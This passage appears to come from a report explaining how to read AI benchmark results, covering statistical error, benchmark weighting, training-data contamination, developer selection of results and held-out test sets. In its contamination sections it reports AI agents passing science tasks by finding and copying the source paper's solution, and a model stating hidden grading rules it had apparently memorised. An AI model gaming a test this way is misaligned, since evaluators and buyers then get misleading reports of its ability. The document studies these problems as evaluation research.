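An average can also give too much weight to one ability by including several tests of it. Artificial Analysis' index lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 under coding and Terminal-Bench-Science under science, but in both tests a model works by typing commands into a computer terminal. Together they make up 25% of the index.

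Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much repeating a benchmark can change a ranking. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies to the data and recalculated the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places when every benchmark counted equally, and by 5.9 places in a simpler average of standardised scores.

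One remedy is to compare written descriptions of the benchmarks and give less weight to any benchmark whose description resembles many others. A benchmark and its four copies then have roughly the combined weight of one benchmark. This reduced the average change in rank from 1.95 places to 0.63.

However, the remedy increased the average movement in rank when few models had scores on the copies. If five copies of a test share one weight, a model with a score on only one of them gets about a fifth of the intended weight for that ability. When only a quarter of the models tested on the original also had scores on the copies, the average movement was 0.76 places with the remedy and 0.68 without it. Calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores for, reduced the movement to 0.15 places. This matters for self-reported scores because companies publish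 results on different benchmarks. In Lin and Lin's data, only about 10% of possible model-benchmark pairs had a score.

Unlike exact copies, two real coding benchmarks contain different tasks, so the second provides some new evidence. Lin and Lin found that including more benchmarks made their ranking better at predicting results on benchmarks they had held back, while reducing the weight of similar ones made no clear difference. It is therefore sensible to keep related tests but divide the weight among them. A reader of a release announcement can do this informally by treating wins on four similar coding tests as closer to one win than to four.

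### How much luck is in a score

Suppose a model would pass a share *p* of all the tasks an evaluator might have chosen. If the evaluator picks *n* tasks independently, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent results divides that variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the average's variance, so halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

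A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 80% to 90%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the model's true score. A score of 50% on the 220 tasks in GDPval's public set has a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% range of 6.6 points either way.

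These ranges cover only luck in the choice of tasks. A wrong answer key or an unsuitable harness can push a score far outside them. Repeated attempts add no new tasks, so three attempts at each of GDPx's 206 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 618 different tasks.

Weighting usually makes a score less precise. A field with weight *w*, *n* tasks and pass rate *p* contributes *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the variance of the average, so a field with few tasks and a large weight adds a lot of noise. The invented example with accounting, law and nursing has 100 tasks. If pass rates were similar across the fields, the equal-field average would be about as precise as a plain average of 77 tasks, and the wage-weighted average about as precise as one of 60. An evaluator may still prefer these weights, but should collect more tasks in the fields with the most weight.

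The same problem affects Artificial Analysis' index. If a model passes half of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, luck in the choice of those tasks gives its result a standard error of 6 points. The test has a weight of 15% in the index, so this error alone would give the index a standard error of 0.9 points. On November 17, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 on the index by 60 to 59, a gap that luck in that one test could explain.

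The formula breaks down when there are very few tasks. If a model passes all five of its accounting tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. Statisticians use an exact interval instead, which leaves out only those pass rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. Here are the exact 95% intervals for five tasks:

| Tasks passed | True pass rate could be |
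|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |

A model with a perfect result might really fail half the time, and a model that passes three tasks could be almost useless or almost perfect. So results on GDPval's public set are almost no evidence of how well a model does the work of a single occupation.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely than these ranges imply if both models attempted the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect.

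Suppose that model A passes 132 of 220 tasks and model B passes 121, a lead of five percentage points. If the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But suppose they attempted the same tasks, and that A alone passed 18 of them while B alone passed 7. The other 195 tasks had the same result for both models, so only those 25 tell us which is better. The standard error is now

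√(18 + 7 − (18 − 7)²/220) / 220

or 2.2 points, and the 95% range for A's lead runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. Anyone who wants to do this calculation needs the result of each task, so a company that publishes only averages prevents readers from making the more precise comparison.

Related tasks have the opposite effect. Vidgen and colleagues set the 480 tasks of the original APEX-Agents in only 33 "worlds", each with its own files and software. If a model misunderstands one company's accounts, it may fail several tasks for the same reason. With about 14.5 tasks per world, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same world, the variance is 1 + 13.5 × 0.1, or about 2.4, times what the simple formula gives. The score is then about as precise as one from 204 independent tasks. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but evaluators who have the results can measure the actual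 value. The problem could be worse in AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks come from only four scenarios.

These calculations weaken some conclusions people draw from GDPx. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.9 points. Assuming the two results are independent and all 206 tasks have equal weight, the 95% range for that difference is about 7.4 points either way. The range should be narrower because both models did the same tasks and their scores average three attempts, but even half of 7.4 points would be more than the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra's 8.4-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is much harder to attribute to chance. Kan and colleagues' claim that GDPx captures the "true relative ranking" of models is therefore better supported for that larger gap than for first and second place.

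### Top models on APEX-Agents

Mercor, the data company behind APEX-Agents, gives an error range for each score. Before Google's Gemini 4 Argon was added, the top three in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* were all Anthropic models, led by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the top five with Argon included, from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

| Model | Score | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | ±4.3 |
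| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | ±4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | ±5.1 |

The ranges look like 95% ranges. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 240 tasks with three runs of each. For a score of 75.5%, the simple formula gives a 95% range of plus or minus 5.4 points for a single run. Averaging three runs should narrow that slightly.

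The error range for the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared error ranges. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 this is 6.8 points, far more than the two points between them. Sonnet ranked first before Argon arrived, but a company that had advertised it as the best model for professional work on that basis would have had little evidence that it was better than Opus.

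Argon leads Sonnet by 6.9 points, slightly more than the 6.4 that luck could plausibly produce, so it is probably better on this kind of task. Their ranges overlap, since Argon's extends down to 78.1% and Sonnet's up to 80.2%. Two models can still be distinguishable when their ranges overlap, though people often assume otherwise. Closing the gap would take bad luck for Argon and good luck for Sonnet at the same time.

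Scores are closer together on APEX-1, Mercor's older benchmark of text-only tasks. The top five models are within 2.5 points of one another, and each has an error range of more than two points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 is in first place, 1.6 points ahead of its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, but that gap is too small to suggest that the newer model is worse.

### Forty-four comparisons

A broad evaluation gives people many chances to find a difference that isn't there. Suppose two models are equally good in all 44 of GDPval's occupations, and someone tests for a difference in each one using a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. They should expect 44 × 0.05, or about two, false differences. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%. A developer could then announce that its new model is significantly better at, for example, real estate and journalism,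 and the calculation behind each claim would be correct even though the models are equally good.

One remedy is to name the occupations of interest before looking at the results. Another is to require much stronger evidence for each occupation. Dividing the 5% threshold by 44 gives about 0.1% per occupation, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

Five tasks per occupation can't meet that threshold. If two models were equally good, one of them would still beat the other on all five tasks one time in 16, which is too often for even the usual 5% level, let alone 0.1%. GDPval's full set, with at least 30 tasks per occupation, could support some claims of this kind, but only where the difference between the models is large.

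When GDPx launched, Kan and colleagues reported that Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly won software engineering and that GPT-6 Astra clearly won recursive self-improvement. GDPx had an average of 19 tasks per field and compared 20 models, so a narrow win in one field is weak evidence that the winner is the best model in that field. It may be the luckiest of several similar models.

### What it takes to call a model the best

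AI researchers often call a model "state of the art" when it has the highest average score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take the phrase to mean more than this, and proposes three checks that need no new experiments. The leader should win on more than 60% of the subjects or datasets in the benchmark. Its average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across subjects. The ranking should also stay the same after removing any fifth of the subjects, including those that favor the leader most.

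Oh applied these checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check. But the leaderboards included speech recognition, video generation and forecasting, and failure rates were lower on the two general language-model benchmarks, at 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench. On MMLU, where the top two models were 0.07 percentage points apart, failures were most common among the top ten, whose rankings attract the most attention.

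The failure rates on MMLU were about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57. Using more subjects reduces the effect of chance on the average, but if one model is better at law and another at physics, a larger benchmark will still show that difference.

The thresholds are partly a matter of judgment. Removing the fifth of subjects where the leader is furthest ahead is a severe test that a model with a small but real advantage could easily fail. The 0.2 threshold is lenient. Across 57 independent subjects, a lead of exactly that size is only about 1.5 standard errors, so a model could pass this check even though its lead might be luck. The checks are therefore useful alongside an error range but can't replace one.

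For close results, Oh recommends more modest wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with the share of subjects the model won. GPT-6.2 Astra does rank first on GDPx's main list. To call it the best model for the most valuable work, one would also want to know how many of the 11 fields it won and whether it would still lead without its two best fields. Kan and colleagues themselves call the model "bad" at software engineering.

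## Checking whether the model had already seen the test

An error range accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that some of them were in the model's training data. If they were, the score may be far too high, yet the error range will look no wider. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to look for signs in the model's behavior that it has seen the tasks before.

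### Four kinds of exposure

A model is most directly exposed to a test when its training data includes the tasks and their answers. A developer who puts them there on purpose is cheating. But they can also get there by accident, when people copy a benchmark onto other web pages and the developer collects those pages along with millions of others. *Measuring what Matters* warns that such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Accidental contamination can inflate a score as much as cheating can, so a buyer should care about both.

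The training data may instead contain reworded or translated tasks. For *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers had an AI model reword all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, without changing any numbers or answers. They mixed 660 of the reworded questions into a model's training data and left out the other 659, so they knew which ones it had seen. A developer who did this to raise a real score would be cheating as much as one who used the original wording.

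Training on similar tasks is usually ordinary preparation, like a law student working through past papers, but people disagree about how similar the tasks can be. Some of the firms that write benchmarks also offer training data. Surge AI, for example, wrote *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests AI agents on tax work in 50 realistic settings, and the company's website lists its benchmarks next to sections called "Off-the-Shelf" and "Training". A developer could buy tasks resembling the test without seeing a test question, though the website doesn't show that any developer has. The same could happen with GDPx, since most of its fields have a single supplier.

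With this kind of training, a model that practises tax work may get better at tax work, which is good for customers, or it may learn only the format of the test and what the graders like. Checking whether the improvement carries over to tasks the developer didn't prepare for can help show which happened. *Measuring what Matters* adds that popular benchmarks shape researchers' methods. Researchers keep whatever raises the score, so over time their techniques come to suit that test even if nobody trains on its tasks.

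A model with web access can also find answers during the test. Whether this is cheating depends on what the test is for. Accountants look up tax rules as part of their job, so a model should be allowed to do the same, but not to look up the answer key. Cursor, which makes programming software, makes a similar distinction for tests built from the history of public projects, where a model with open access can find the known fix instead of working one out.

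### Searching the training data

A developer can search its training data for passages that share long runs of words with a benchmark, and remove them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice. But the search easily misses reworded passages. One GSM8K question reads "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week" and asks how many pages he writes in a year. A search for identical passages would miss "Every week, two of James's friends each get two three-page letters from him", although the answer is still 624. Software that compares meanings can catch some rewordings, but someone has to decide how similar a passage must be to count as a match. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's report of the result.

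Benchmark builders can make the search easier by putting a marker string, a long sequence of random characters, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, its developer probably trained it on a document that included the string. However, the marker won't keep the questions out of the training data if somebody copies them into a forum post without it, or if a developer doesn't filter for it. Reciting the string also doesn't prove that a model saw the questions, because it could have learned the string from a page that only discusses the benchmark.

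### Asking the model to recite the test

Another method is to show the model part of a benchmark and see whether it can supply the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a strict version of this test on four publicly available base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash then wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of them.

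The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the stored answer. They then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GPQA-Main is the larger set that GPQA Diamond comes from.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA-Main leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
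|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the last column understates what the models can do, since a model could have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's GSM8K score, for example, drops from 91% to 17%, and it can surely solve more than a sixth of primary-school problems. The results also don't directly measure the finished products that companies advertise. Outsiders can't run this test if a company keeps its base models private.

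A model may also have trained on a question even if it can't reproduce the benchmark's version exactly. ERNIE wrote out 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests. This is probably because the two benchmarks store different solutions, so a problem the model has memorized from HumanEval doesn't count as a match in HumanEval+.

Recitation tests can raise false alarms too. One of the 20 benchmarks, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that has just read one can write the other. For each of the four models, 13% to 14% of it appeared to have leaked. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a milder test, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tried to fill in a missing part of a question. They succeeded much less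 often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still succeeded on some of the new problems, and the researchers suspect that patterns in the answer options made some of the missing parts guessable.

Agent benchmarks allow another check because evaluators don't show the model the rules for passing a task. If a model states one of these hidden rules as though its instructions had included it, it may well have seen the test before. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro did this in 23% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. K3.1 Pro also kept following such rules after the task had changed to contradict them.

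*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the check on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and found that K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on one. An AI model did the counting, and some hidden rules are easy to guess. On a task about harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, for example, K3.1 Pro stated the permitted range of each voice, which it might have learned from a music textbook. But lucky guesses don't easily explain why it stated hidden rules on so many more tasks than K3. The finding matters for broad evaluations because Artificial Analysis includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its index.

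### Comparing older and newer tasks

Developers usually announce a training cut-off, the date at which a model's training data ends. If a model passes 70% of the tasks published before that date and 50% of those published after it, the gap may be because the model saw some of the earlier tasks in training. An outsider can make this comparison without seeing the training data, and it can reveal exposure to paraphrased tasks that a text search would miss.

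But the newer tasks may be harder, or may depend on events the model hasn't learned about, such as a change in tax law. Evaluators can check for a difference in difficulty by giving both sets to an older model that couldn't have seen either. The announced date may also be unreliable if the developer added newer material late in training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related test, checking whether scores rise suspiciously after a benchmark's release, using other benchmarks for comparison. All these comparisons need a steady supply of dated tasks, which is easier to find in competitive programming than in nursing.

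### Writing a fresh set of questions

The most convincing check is usually to write new questions that closely match the old ones and see whether the model does worse on them. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K. They asked people to write new problems without AI, giving each writer three GSM8K problems as examples and a target number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this step and 1,375 passed a final quality check. The team then removed more so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

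If the new problems were harder than GSM8K's, models would do worse on them even without contamination. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two early models that couldn't have been trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

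Some newer models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with drops in accuracy of up to 8%. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's exact text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But the affected models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 had a 6% drop and still solved more than half of the new problems.

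A model that shows no drop on a matched set may still have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. More probably, the model had become so good at arithmetic that seeing the answers no longer helped much. A matched set therefore measures how much exposure raised the score, which is usually what a reader most wants to know.

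The most recent comparable study uses altered tasks instead of new ones. In October 2026, Gavin and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE and changes details, such as requiring lowercase filenames. DeepSWE should be hard to contaminate because, according to Epoch AI, its creators wrote all 113 tasks from scratch and models attempt them without internet access. Yet when the *Benchleaking* researchers ran both versions of the 89 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

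These drops are larger than those on GSM1k, but they are weaker evidence of exposure. A programmer who had never seen the original task could also easily overlook an unusual filename rule. The researchers didn't measure how people or older models did on the altered tasks, so we can't tell how much harder those tasks are. Still, both models handle small variations on the same work less well than their DeepSWE scores suggest, and a customer's tasks will usually be variations.

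### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created less than two years earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, and the benchmark is contaminated. Its 500 tasks come from real bug fixes in 12 public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data.

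OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so even a small amount of exposure could look like half a year of progress. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing requirements, so memorization may not explain all 31 solutions.

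OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so after receiving only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct fix and could have given hints, OpenAI used another AI model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

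This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so nobody can calculate how much contamination raised any model's score, or whether one company benefited more than another. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason for retiring the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals look better. OpenAI's account is more credible because it includes evidence against its own model, but that doesn't rule out a strategic motive.

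OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model recited a complete fix. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't exclude the broken ones and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra also found warnings about memorisation in the footnotes to OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7, though both companies still reported the affected scores.

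### Finding the answers during the test

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports an audit of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. The highest rate of misleading passes was on Frontier Science, a set of difficult science problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 480 attempts each. Of these 960 attempts, 494 passed, and an AI auditor flagged 331 of the passes as misleading. In most of the flagged passes, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution, although the question was meant to test whether the agent could work one out.

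The 67% figure therefore applies only to successful runs. Rejecting every flagged run would lower the pass rate from 51% to 17%. The true rate is probably higher, since some agents would have solved the problem without the paper. On the benchmark's own scoring, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403.

The auditor seems to miss more cases of copying than it wrongly flags. On 53 runs that people had also reviewed, it flagged 29 of the 38 in which they saw copying and 2 of the 12 that they judged genuine. In the other three, the model had apparently answered from memory without using any tools, and the audit wasn't meant to count such cases. Checking for web searches therefore can't replace checking whether the model saw the test in training.

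Shao and colleagues note that an agent can get a misleading score without breaking any rules. An agent with a search tool may reasonably look for a published solution, as any sensible scientist would. Evaluators can turn off the search tool, but then they can't test how well the agent does research. They can also commission problems with unpublished solutions, which takes more work but keeps the test realistic.

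The auditor flagged a much smaller share of runs on most of the other benchmarks. It flagged 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, a benchmark of research tasks, but no more than 22% on any of the rest and none on several. For five benchmarks, the researchers had picked out suspicious runs in advance, so those rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole. Some of the researchers work at Tencent, and the five internal benchmarks in the audit had only 3 flagged runs out of 981. These internal benchmarks may be well designed, but outsiders can't inspect them to check.

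An evaluator can also accidentally give the model access to the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how a fairly small model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the existing solutions. The result attracted attention for several days before the mistake became public.

### Why more fields make checking harder

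A benchmark with tasks from 40 professions may draw on 40 kinds of source. Someone checking the programming tasks can search public software projects, but legal tasks might resemble court filings, and medical tasks might resemble published case reports. A model has probably also seen more test material from some fields than from others. Much software is public while most client files are not, so contamination might make a model look better at programming relative to law than it really is.

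A leak of test tasks in a few fields barely changes the average score. Suppose a model can pass 60% of the tasks in each of 40 professions, the benchmark has five tasks per profession, and the training data included every task from three of the professions. The model now passes all 15 of those tasks instead of about nine. Its overall score rises by three points, from 60% to 63%, which is less than the standard error of 3.5 points.

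Looking at each profession separately doesn't help much either. With a 60% chance on each task, the model would get a perfect result by luck alone in about three of the 40 professions. The leak would raise that to about six, and no one could tell from the scores which three were contaminated.

Similarly, MiMo-V2.5 wrote out nearly three-quarters of HumanEval, and marking those problems wrong cut its score on that benchmark by 73 points. If all 20 benchmarks count equally, this lowers its average by only about 3.7 points.

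A fresh matched set would be better at finding leaks, but creating one takes far more work for professional tasks than for arithmetic. Producing the human work for comparison takes about seven hours per task, so replacing GDPval's 220 public tasks would take about 1,540 hours, not counting the time to review tasks and grade answers. The evaluator would also need people from all 44 occupations to judge whether the new tasks were as hard as the old ones.

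### Benchmarks that developers own or pay for

A company that owns a benchmark may be able to see tasks and answers that its competitors can't. OpenAI, which built GDPval, has 1,100 tasks for it that aren't public. OpenAI says that experts wrote the tasks privately, which protects well against them spreading across the web but not against their use inside OpenAI. The company doesn't say in the same article whether it keeps the tasks from the people who train its models. A competitor's model came first when GDPval launched, so owning the benchmark didn't guarantee a win, but that result isn't evidence about models OpenAI has trained since.

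OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, in what The Decoder describes as a secret arrangement. After the funding became public, Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though not to a held-out set. It said the two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept it. Even without training on the problems, a company could use them to choose between versions of a model, which would favor the version that suits the test.

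Meta's connection to Humanity's Last Exam is less direct. Alexandr Wang led Scale AI while it helped create the exam, and in 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale, he moved to Meta to run its AI work. The exam's 2,500 questions are public, so they give Meta no special advantage. The organisers also kept a private set to detect models that had overfitted to the public questions. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at Meta has seen that set, and Wang's previous job is not evidence that it leaked. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that Scale also released SWE-Bench Pro, so Meta's connection extends to that benchmark too.

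A developer can reduce these doubts by saying who had access to the tasks and when, and whether those people also worked on training. An independent body could then check the access records. Better still, that body could hold some tasks that the developer has never received.

### What held-out sets leave to trust

A held-out set keeps the tasks off the public web, so they can't get into the training data by accident. This matters because, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, evaluators can sometimes detect contamination but can't undo it. M-GATE, a benchmark of language skills, therefore keeps its whole test private and publishes only examples that aren't in it.

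But secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions. With a private test, they have to trust its owner to find faulty tasks, treat every developer equally and report the results honestly.

Testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers also requires sending the tasks there. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, believing that companies don't usually train on such requests. As a precaution, they kept a few finished problems private. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 so that others could inspect it. Repeated testing also weakens a held-out set, because a developer that keeps getting scores back can learn what raises them without reading the questions.

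Publishing scores on both public and held-out tasks would help readers spot contamination, although the comparison isn't very sensitive. If a model passed about half of GDPval's tasks, its scores on the 220 public tasks and the other 1,100 would have to differ by more than about seven points before luck became an unlikely explanation. For OpenAI's own models, even equal scores would be weak evidence against contamination, because OpenAI has both sets of tasks.

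## Deciding which results to publish

By launch day, a developer usually has more results than it can fit into an announcement. Its researchers may have tested several versions of the model at several effort levels and repeated some runs. The developer then chooses which results to publish, normally after seeing all of them. This choice can make the model look better than it is, even if every published number is accurate.

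### Five choices

A developer that has seen its results can still choose:

- which benchmarks to include
- which version of the model the scores describe
- which run or effort level to report
- which rival models to put in the table
- whose figures to use for those rivals (their makers', a leaderboard's or its own)

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement has a table with 40 rows, but its opening paragraph mentions only three of the scores, all between 98% and 100%. The table has a column for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, but 23 of the column's 40 cells are empty. For example, the row for Agents' Last Exam includes scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 but not for Fable 5.1. Thirteen rows include no competitor.

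Many of the gaps probably have innocent causes. A rival's newest model may have come out too late to test, and OpenAI says it omitted two Claude models from three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. OpenAI also published some unflattering results, with a Claude model leading in five of the 27 rows that include a competitor.

However, three of those five are among the table's six coding rows, and the announcement's text calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra trails by only 0.2 to 1.1 points in those three rows, so the claim isn't absurd, but a reader who skips the table won't know that it is debatable.

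### What 139 releases had in common

The best evidence on how developers choose benchmarks comes from Baack and colleagues. They picked 11 leading developers, seven from the US and Europe and four from China, and read the main announcement for each of the 139 models these companies released in 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They found none for 27 of the models, and 231 different benchmarks across the other 112.

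Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently, two releases picked at random would both have included it about 22% of the time. For the tenth most popular, which appeared in 24.5% of releases, the figure would be 6%. A buyer with two announcements will therefore often find few scores to compare.

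Developers also disagreed about what a given benchmark tests. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" results may be comparing a programming test with a physics test.

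All this makes models hard to compare, but it doesn't prove that developers hid bad results. Some of the 139 models may handle only images or sound, so a law exam wouldn't be a useful test of them. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so developers couldn't have used them on models released earlier that year. 36 of the benchmarks, including ten from OpenAI, came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them on its own models, and competitors may not have wanted to adopt a rival's test.

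Baack and colleagues also looked only at announcements, so a score missing from their data may still be in the system card. This clearly happens with safety results. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for things like bias or resistance to malicious instructions, yet developers commonly publish such results in their technical documents. Developers left these results out of their announcements because of the topic, so the omission doesn't mean the results were bad.

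More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported errors in its answer key in July 2025. This is weak evidence that developers care little about a benchmark's quality, because the exam was new that year and still gaining users, so many of those mentions would have come late in the year anyway.

To show that developers hide bad results, someone would need a list of every benchmark each developer ran, and only the developers have those lists. An outsider can at best notice that a company has dropped a benchmark it used for its last model, as OpenAI did with GDPval, and look for an independent score on it.

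### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer runs one model on one benchmark five times and publishes the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the published score will exceed the model's long-run average by about 1.7 points on average (1.163 standard deviations). It will be above the long-run average 31 times in 32, since each run has an even chance of landing above it.

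The next table extends this to other numbers of runs. The last column assumes an equally good rival whose score comes from a single run.

| Runs to choose from | Average gain from publishing the best | Chance of beating the equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 points | 67% |
| 3 | 1.3 points | 75% |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 83% |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 91% |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 95% |

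The last column doesn't depend on scores following a bell curve. If one model is run five times and an equally good model is run once, each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the first model has the top score five times out of six.

A developer can publish inflated scores without being dishonest. An engineer might find a faulty setting in the first run, fix it, see a better score and stop there. If the first score had been surprisingly high, the engineer might never have looked for a fault. A developer that investigates only disappointing results will publish scores that are too high on average, even if every fault it fixes is real.

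Choosing among versions of a model is partly different, because one version may really be better. Suppose a developer has five versions whose true abilities vary with a standard deviation of one point, and luck in the test varies their scores by the same amount. The version with the best score will on average beat the mean of the five by about 1.6 points, but only half of that lead will reflect greater ability. The developer is right to release that version, but should then test it again and publish the second score, which was not selected for being high.

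Choosing which benchmarks to report can inflate results more than choosing among runs, because scores often vary more by chance with the choice of tasks than between runs. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on six broad evaluations, and each measured difference has a standard error of three points. The developer's model will come out ahead on at least one evaluation about 98% of the time, and its best result will show a lead of 3.8 points on average.

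Kostiuk and Enevoldsen measured a similar effect for the wording of instructions. In *One prompt is not enough* (2026), they tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search or sort it. They ran each model on 11 tasks with about 40 sensible instructions per task. One model rose from fifth to third when they gave it its best instruction for each task and left its rivals with the default.

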